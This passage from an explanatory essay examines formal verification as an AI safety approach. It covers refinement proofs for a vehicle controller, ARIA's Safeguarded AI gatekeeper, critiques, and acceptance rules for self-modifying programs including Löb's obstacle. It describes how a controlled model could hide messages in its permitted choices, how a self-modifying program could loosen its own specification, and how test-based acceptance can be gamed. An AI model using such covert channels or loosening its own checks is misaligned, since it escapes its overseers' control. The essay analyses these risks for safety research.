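The pedestrian's choice is demonic, so the proof must hold for u = 2. That requires v² + 14v + 20 ≤ 400, which limits C to about 13.7 m/s, compared with 15.6 m/s for a stationary obstacle.

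Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same treatment for people in general. Nobody has a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand, so they suggest that the world model list possible behaviours and the verifier check all of them. If the world model also contains probabilities, the verifier computes the lowest expected value of [gap ≥ 0], which is the guaranteed probability of safety.

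The developer also needs the real street to do only what the model allows. If we could write the street as a program Real, the requirement would be World ⊑ Real. By monotonicity, C ; World ⊑ C ; Real, so the proof about the model would carry over to the street. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 m/s refines the model, but a cyclist who approaches at 5 m/s does not. With the cyclist, the vehicle at 13.7 m/s would need about 11 metres more than it has.

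The paper comes closest to data refinement in a footnote, which defines when a model is a sound abstraction of the real dynamics. If f is a real step, g is a step of the model and a links real states to the model's states, the condition is

f ; a ⪯ a ; g

This has the same form as the rule for backward simulation, report′ ; B ⊆ B ; report, with reality as the new component and the model as the old one.

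As with a filter, the guarantee does not depend on how developers made the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues expect each new system to take much less work to verify once there is a specification and a way to check systems against it.

### The gap between model and world

A developer can prove things about C and World because both are mathematical objects. The street is not, so only observation can support the claim that World ⊑ Real. Even with a level 4 world model, the proof is about the laws of physics as scientists have written them down, although these laws are very well tested.

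A developer can fix a program that does not refine its specification, but if the street does not refine the model, the developer can only make the model more permissive. The controller must then be more cautious, as the table shows for the pedestrian 40 metres away.

| Fastest approach that the model allows | Highest speed for the vehicle |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 15.6 m/s |
| 2 m/s | 13.7 m/s |
| 5 m/s | 11.2 m/s |
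| 10 m/s | 7.9 m/s |
| no limit | none, not even 0 |

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a team can include its doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system satisfies the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the vehicle decides once a second, the guarantee is 99.6% for an hour of driving, but only 37% for a million decisions, or about 278 hours. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues, so that each proof covers fewer steps. The team still has to estimate ε from data.

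They also call for a model monitor and a trusted backup, like those some filters use. The monitor is needed because the guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor tests the model. One commenter on a later defence of the approach, who had attended the workshop where the researchers drafted the paper, objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The objection is mistaken, but it does show that "guaranteed safe" can sound like a larger promise than the framework makes.

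In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro tried to narrow the gap from the hardware upwards. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, the proposal responds to attackers who have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware. It starts with simple sensors, memory and processors that come with physics-based proofs and reveal any tampering. Engineers combine these into larger systems, whose proofs rest on the proofs of the parts, much as in refinement. Suggested early products include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in certain places.

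They would also replace neural networks with ordinary verified software where possible. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example in which a network had learned to add. An automated method extracted the algorithm as Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny that it adds any numbers correctly. He argued that general AI without quantitative safety limits should be illegal, as drugs without them are.

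### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, has put £59 million behind a programme to develop such guarantees. The original plan, by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent act only within agreed specifications. Adapted versions of leading AI models would do three jobs:

- help experts to write world models and specifications that people can audit
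- search for proofs that limit the probability of harm, and write them in a form that a verified program can check
- turn a powerful model into a neural network that is easier to verify

By its end, the programme was to demonstrate an AI system that performed better and more robustly than existing operations in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. Full use of the system had to be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple hoped that this would persuade competing countries and companies to use the most capable AI only behind such gatekeepers. He estimated that cooperation could become rational if the approach made the world safe enough in less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

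In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new leading model had been more capable than he expected, so general models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been selected. The machine-written proofs of 2026 support his prediction about general models, at least for software.

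ARIA then dropped the next round of funding for physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that the programme had wrongly expected developers to keep high-risk AI from open release. In spring 2026 Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped shape the programme from the start, replaced him as director. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as normal for an agency whose directors serve fixed terms.

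Ammann's revised *Safeguarded AI* plan of May 2026 moves the £18 million set aside for specialised AI to open-source tools that help AI agents and people write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and now aims to make society more resilient. The plan includes using learned certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easier to check. A loop's variant is a simple certificate. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the money goes to helping people audit them. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

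By mid-2026, ARIA had reported mostly groundwork. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, and was looking for ways to use the models with industry. Other teams were defining the mathematical languages for world models. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, some of this theoretical work has ended and some is continuing. The original plan aimed for an AI system in real use with a quantitative safety guarantee, and ARIA had not reported one.

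Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between, for example, parts of a power grid. Verifying a firewall is much closer to established refinement work than controlling the grid itself. The world model mainly has to describe processors and network traffic, which people designed, so the claim that the world refines the model is easier to support. Even a firewall that works perfectly, however, does not stop an authorised user from giving a harmful command.

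### Can anyone specify harm?

The pedestrian example shows one difficulty in specifying safety. Suppose the vehicle is standing still and a person one metre away walks into it at 2 m/s. The gap becomes negative, so the specification counts this as a failure of the vehicle. To exclude such cases, the specification has to define what counts as causing a collision. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally, though theoretical proposals exist. A simpler substitute may work in normal conditions but fail when an AI system optimises against it.

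Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a specification can cautiously exclude a set of dangerous states, one setting at a time, without covering everything people value. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a requirement for the whole system is sometimes easier to write than one for a part. For instance, nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, but the minimum gap between a vehicle and a person is easy to state.

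These replies work for vehicles and power grids but not for chatbots, and Ammann agrees that natural language is too open for the approach. Harm is hard to specify, which is a problem for every method that needs an explicit goal. Refinement proofs can still be correct, but they are possible only for tasks where someone can state what should be proved.

### Modelling bodies and people

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. In his example, engineers proved that the software that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars was free of certain internal errors, but not that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

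Dickson considers the most serious AI threats much harder to model than a landing. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

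Ammann replies that a guarantee does not require an exact prediction. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, modelling only a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. The sequence would pass if no pair could let the virus in. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, just as a controller that assumes pedestrians may run drives more slowly than it usually needs to.

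She is right that a cautious model can leave out most of the detail, but it must include every route to harm. Dickson mentions one that this test does not cover, inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Developers could add that route to the model, but no proof can show that the model then includes every route. This is the hardest objection to answer, and it concerns World ⊑ Real, not the refinement proof for the system.

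Dalrymple and colleagues make the more general argument that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only needs a model accurate enough for one plan to succeed, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. The attacker's model may also be impossible for people to audit. They argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that these are at least written down in a world model.

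Ammann limits the claim to non-chaotic fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out. This answers much of Dickson's criticism, but it does so by no longer covering some of the most serious threats, such as persuasive disinformation.

### Large networks and hidden messages

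Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the weights of large models are impossible to reason about formally. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the approach does not attempt to do so. The verifier checks a plan or a small controller that the large model proposes, as a filter checks a speed. The objection would affect a plan to verify a leading language model directly, since the equivalence proofs described earlier reached only networks with a few thousand nodes, but it does not affect refinement or this version of the proposal.

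Hatfield-Dodds supports verified tools but doubts they could compete with general AI or replace other safety research. ARIA's original demonstration might have helped to answer the economic question of whether such tools can compete.

A dangerous model could also send information through the choices that a specification leaves open. If a controller has 16 acceptable speeds at each decision, each choice can carry 4 bits. At one decision a second, the controller could send 1,800 bytes an hour to anyone who measures the vehicle's speed. This objection applies to refinement itself, unlike the objections about the world, because it is another case of the refinement paradox.

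Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The model can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But this gives up the freedom to change behaviour. As a compromise, she also suggests limiting how much information the model's choice of solution can carry.

### The NIST argument

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. The proof, from Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

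Vassilev treats the guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement if it can verify a proof of that statement. The statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits" is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts x, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of up to n bits.

A program can go through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts the statement. The only part of this program that depends on n is the number n itself, which takes about 20 bits when n is a million, so for large n the program is much shorter than n bits. If it output a prompt x, the checker would have accepted something false, because a short program would output x. So a reliable checker does not accept the statement for any prompt, although the statement is true for infinitely many.

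The argument shows that a checker cannot prove certain facts about the length of programs. It does not establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, because a guardrail can recognise forbidden prompts without knowing how long the shortest program for each one is. The program in the proof goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes that a computer can already recognise them. Some simple guardrails also block every forbidden prompt, such as one that blocks everything or one that admits only a thousand prompts that people have checked.

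Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, where prompt length is limited. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt, so the checker is correct not to verify it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses a different theorem, proved by Henry Rice in 1953, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This limit applies to refinement, but developers do not need a method that works for every program. They write one program together with its proof, and the acceptance rule rejects any program that comes without a proof. Gödel's theorem also means that some correct programs have no proof in a given system, so the rule will reject some good changes, but it will not accept a bad one for that reason.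 Similarly, a gatekeeper that blocks every plan it cannot verify may be less useful than a perfect one, but it is no less safe.

Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the theorem. NIST recommends that developers search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly when a guardrail fails. This is sensible for a chatbot, because nobody can write a usable postcondition for one.

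## Could a program that modifies itself accept changes this way?

A gatekeeper checks plans and controllers that come from elsewhere. Some programs now rewrite their own code, so the old version proposes its replacement, and an automatic acceptance rule determines whether to install it. The rule may have to be applied hundreds of times, with no developer reviewing each change.

Suppose the speed controller can edit its own code. With 40 metres free, the code is v := 10, and the program proposes v := 18. Four acceptance rules are possible:

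- The new version must be equivalent to the old one.
- The new version must refine a fixed specification, here Stop.
- There must be a proof that the change raises expected utility.
- The new version must score higher in tests.

Requiring equivalence rules out 18 m/s and allows only changes that keep the same results, such as faster code. *LARK* (2026) applies this rule to programs for graphics chips. Language-model agents write the fast version, and Lean checks a proof that it computes the same thing as a reference definition. Experts settle on the model of the chip beforehand. An AI system that rewrote the code it runs on under this rule would get faster without changing its answers.

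Refinement of Stop accepts the change to 18 m/s. It would also accept a change back to 10 m/s, or to 0, because it does not compare the old and new versions. The other two rules compare them, one by proof and the other by testing.

### Proving that a change pays

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that approves rewrites. It starts with a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the surroundings, the starting code and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the machine's remaining life. The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that installing it now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Once the searcher finds both, the program installs the rewrite.

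If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and may find something better. Suppose the free distance stays at 40 metres, the reward is the distance covered in the next 100 seconds, and the axioms imply that the searcher will find the top safe speed of 20 m/s in one more second. Waiting gives a reward of 10 + 99·20 = 1,990 metres. The machine therefore does not install a rewrite that sets 18 m/s and deletes the searcher, which gives 1,800 metres, but it does install one that sets 18 m/s and keeps searching, which gives 18 + 1,980 = 1,998 metres. By this reasoning, Schmidhuber proves that every installed rewrite is better than waiting for any alternative, provided the axioms are consistent.

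Whether the machine accepts 18 m/s depends on the utility function. Suppose utility is the speed plus a bonus of 50 for stopping in time, and the brakes are weak with probability p. Going from 10 to 18 m/s adds 8 to utility, but the vehicle then fails to stop in time when the brakes are weak, so the expected gain is 8 − 50p. If p is 0.1, the gain is 3 and the machine accepts. If the axioms imply only that p is between 0.05 and 0.2, the change could bring anything from a gain of 5.5 to a loss of 2. The machine cannot prove that the change helps, so it stays at 10 m/s.

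Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, which for today's AI systems would be most of them. For example, whether a coding agent benefits from an extra search tool depends on how its language model was trained, and nobody has axioms for that.

### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its Python code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks. It archives every version that still runs and can still edit code, and versions with higher scores are more likely to be chosen as parents of new versions.

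After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best version solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, up from 20% for the first version. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had given itself a more precise editing tool and had begun making several attempts and picking the best. The improvements also raised the score of a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% with the first version's code to 59.5% with the best version's.

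Two ancestors of the version with the best SWE-bench score did worse on it than their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them. In the experiment without an archive, one bad change made later progress harder. These results are a reason to keep weaker versions for experiments, but not to use them in a vehicle.

Nobody has measured comparable gains from a Gödel machine. But a change accepted on a test score can still introduce new errors, and a program that keeps modifying itself has many chances to introduce them. If the brakes are weak on one run in ten, 20 test runs at 18 m/s miss the problem 12% of the time. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) measured such side effects in an agent that proposed lasting changes to its own behaviour. An outside program replayed earlier cases and rejected 383 changes. Of these, 211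 fixed the failure that prompted them but made some protected behaviour worse. Each replay covered at most two protected cases, so it probably missed other side effects. Performance also fell as accepted changes accumulated, although each had passed the check.

Later systems change how the search works. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the success of their descendants. The paper also notes that gains at the end of a run do not show whether any single edit addressed the failure that prompted it.

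The table applies the four rules at 40 metres. Stopping from 21 m/s takes 44.1 metres, so that speed breaks the stopping rule.

| Acceptance rule | From 10 to 18 m/s | From 18 to 21 m/s | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the old version | rejects | rejects | versions whose equivalence nobody has proved |
| Refines Stop | accepts | rejects | which of two safe speeds is better |
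| Proved to raise utility (bonus 50, p = 0.1) | accepts | rejects | changes whose benefit depends on unknown facts |
| Scores higher in tests of speed and stopping | accepts if the brakes work in the tests | accepts if every test road has 45 metres free | behaviour that the tests leave out |

No automatic rule can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove this with a program that runs the acceptance rule on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If "improvement" means that the vehicle goes faster than 10 m/s, such a program could drive at 0 m/s if accepted and 18 m/s if rejected, so either verdict is wrong. Making the rule random or hiding it doesn't remove the problem. This program doesn't affect Stop, because both speeds are safe. A program that drives at 25 m/s if accepted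 and 18 m/s if rejected would be safe only when rejected, so a sound rule has to reject it.

### Why a fixed specification prevents drift

If every version must refine the same specification S, the number of earlier changes does not matter. The hundredth controller, like the first, satisfies v² ≤ 400 because it has been proved to refine S. By contrast, if each version could go up to 1 m/s faster than the last, eleven changes could take the vehicle from 10 to 21 m/s, which is over the limit.

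A program can get worse through a series of updates that all pass the same test. In a construction by Moser and colleagues, a program solves all ten of its tasks correctly but exceeds the test's time limit on each one. Its test score is therefore 0, while its true score, which ignores the time limit, is 10. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task to pass and makes it fail another at any speed. After five updates, all of them accepted, the test score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit. A specification that required ten correct answers would have rejected the first update.

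The argument for S assumes that the program cannot change S or the acceptance rule. In Morgan's notation, the list of changeable variables would include v and the controller's code but not the specification or the checker, just as it excludes the stored distance. In practice, engineers have to enforce this from outside the program. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own code around a fixed core. The core rejects any edit that changes even one byte of the core's files, and it scores results in a separate sandbox. Even so, two of the tests the human operator had written were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them.

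### When the specification can change too

Any mistakes in a fixed specification also stay there, so somebody will eventually want to revise it. Suppose the program may revise the specification itself, as long as the current program satisfies the new one. The limit is 20 m/s and the program drives at 18. It can raise the limit to 22, since 18 is still allowed, and then raise its speed to 22. If it keeps raising the limit and then its speed by 2 m/s, the vehicle drives at 50 m/s after fifteen revisions of the limit, and every change has passed its check.

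A stricter rule requires each new specification to refine the old one, S ⊑ S′. Anything that refines S′ then also refines S, so the original guarantee still holds after any number of revisions. The program could replace Stop with the vehicle filter's rule, which allows only about 15.6 m/s. It could then no longer use 18 m/s, and it could never return to Stop. Under this rule, loosening a specification requires a decision from outside the program.

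Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can change its utility function only if it can prove that the change is an improvement under the old function. A machine whose goal is to cover distance therefore could not adopt the goal of standing still. The rule also prevents some corrections. If the original function omitted the secrecy of a van's load, adding it would bring no gain under the old function, so the machine could not prove that the change was an improvement.

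Some recent systems do let the acceptance standard change. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, cited in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), evolves agents together with their evaluators. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a revised improvement process may relax its acceptance criteria, so developers must recheck any guarantee they established for the old process.

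### Löb's obstacle

The checker is also a program, and a self-modifying system might want a better one. Suppose the system M accepts a change only with a proof in a logical system T. It now considers building a successor M′ that works the same way. To approve M′ in advance, M has to prove that every speed M′ will ever adopt is safe. Since M′ adopts a speed x when it finds a proof in T that x is safe, M needs to prove, for every x,

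if T proves that x is safe, then x is safe

A speed of x = 25 at 40 metres is unsafe, because 625 > 400, and T can prove that. The statement therefore amounts to "T does not prove that 25 is safe". T could prove 25 safe only if it contradicted itself, so the statement is true exactly when T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. M therefore cannot approve M′, even though M′ uses the same logic as M.

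Löb's theorem, from 1955, is the general result. For any statement A, if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A. Suppose T proves that implication, and add "not A" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove A, which is the same as proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so T proves A. M can therefore guarantee its successor's conclusions only where it can already prove them itself.

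Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. "Tiling" agents approve successors similar to themselves, in a repeating pattern. The obstacle also limits the Gödel machine, whose optimality theorem assumes the axioms are consistent. The machine can still prove that many rewrites are beneficial, such as one that doubles the speed of part of its proof searcher, but it may be unable to prove a benefit that depends on trusting all of the successor's future proofs.

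*Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that the barrier rests on too strong a definition of consistency, because arithmetic can verify, for each of its derivations, that the derivation contains no contradiction. That would suit a checker that receives proofs one at a time. But M has to approve M′ before any of the new proofs exist, so it needs the general statement that no derivation contains a contradiction.

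### Trusting a checker without proving it from inside

The simplest way around the obstacle is to use a fixed checker outside the program to examine each change. M then never has to prove that M′ is trustworthy. The checker accepts a proposal to drive at 25 m/s only if it comes with a valid proof. The rule S ⊑ P′ already works this way.

People still have to trust the checker. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), two 2026 releases of Lean fixed four faults in its core that affected soundness. An OpenAI model helped to find one, and adversarial testing by AI found the other three. An OpenAI agent turned one of the faults into two ways of proving a false statement. A program that searches widely for changes the checker accepts could also come across such faults. The paper suggests keeping the core small enough for people to read, rechecking proofs with an independent checker,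 or proving the core correct in another logical system.

The program can also replace its checker if the old system can prove that the new checker accepts a statement only if T proves it. This compares two programs and does not require T to prove its own consistency, so Gödel's theorem does not rule it out. Anyone who trusted the old checker can then trust the new one, which may be much faster. A repair that only makes a faulty checker reject more would also pass, but every change the faulty version accepted would need to be checked again.

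To prove that a checker accepts only true statements, developers need a stronger logic outside it. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker for programs that users load into an operating system's core. Its developers proved in Lean that whatever it accepts is correct. They keep its rewrite rules in a table, so they can add a rule by proving only that rule.

CakeML solves a similar problem for compilers. A compiler is normally compiled by an older compiler, which may have faults. CakeML's developers wrote their compiler, for a version of the programming language ML, inside the proof assistant HOL4 and proved that it preserves the behaviour of the programs it translates. They then ran the compiler on itself within HOL4's logic, without using an unverified compiler. This produced machine code and a theorem that the code correctly implements the verified compiler. HOL4, a separate program, still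 checked the proofs. Researchers later used CakeML to build Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. Candle's soundness proof needs an assumption about sets that HOL Light's own logic cannot prove, as expected from Gödel's theorem.

A system could use a series of increasingly strong logics. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, but the tenth successor uses T and cannot approve another in this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to continue the sequence indefinitely. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of their constructions, in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*,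 showed that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors in environments with a particular causal structure. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide, as a vehicle with uncertain brakes would have to.

### What current systems prove, and what they only test

The self-modifying systems of 2026 that come closest to accepting changes by proof use proofs to check their results but tests to judge changes to themselves. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote its own proof-finding tools and methods over 15 generations. Lean checked every proof the agent produced, but only benchmark scores showed whether a rewrite had helped. In *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (2026), the system likewise adopts a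 change to an agent's proof-writing procedure if the change does well on development tasks. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a language model writes programs that change its own weights, and the system keeps a change only if it passes a fixed outside test with problems the model never sees.

This division is reasonable as long as the checker and the specification stay fixed, because a worse search method then only wastes time. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, measured the difference on small logic programs that a repair agent had to correct. When the agent learned from counterexamples, it averaged 10.4 calls to the checker instead of 1,094 and could still solve the same 2,187 tasks. Under tighter permissions, which let the agent edit only some parts of each program, 81 tasks had an acceptable solution. Solving more would have required different permissions,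 however good the search became. A self-modifying program can therefore improve its own search without outside approval, but it needs that approval to change what it may do.
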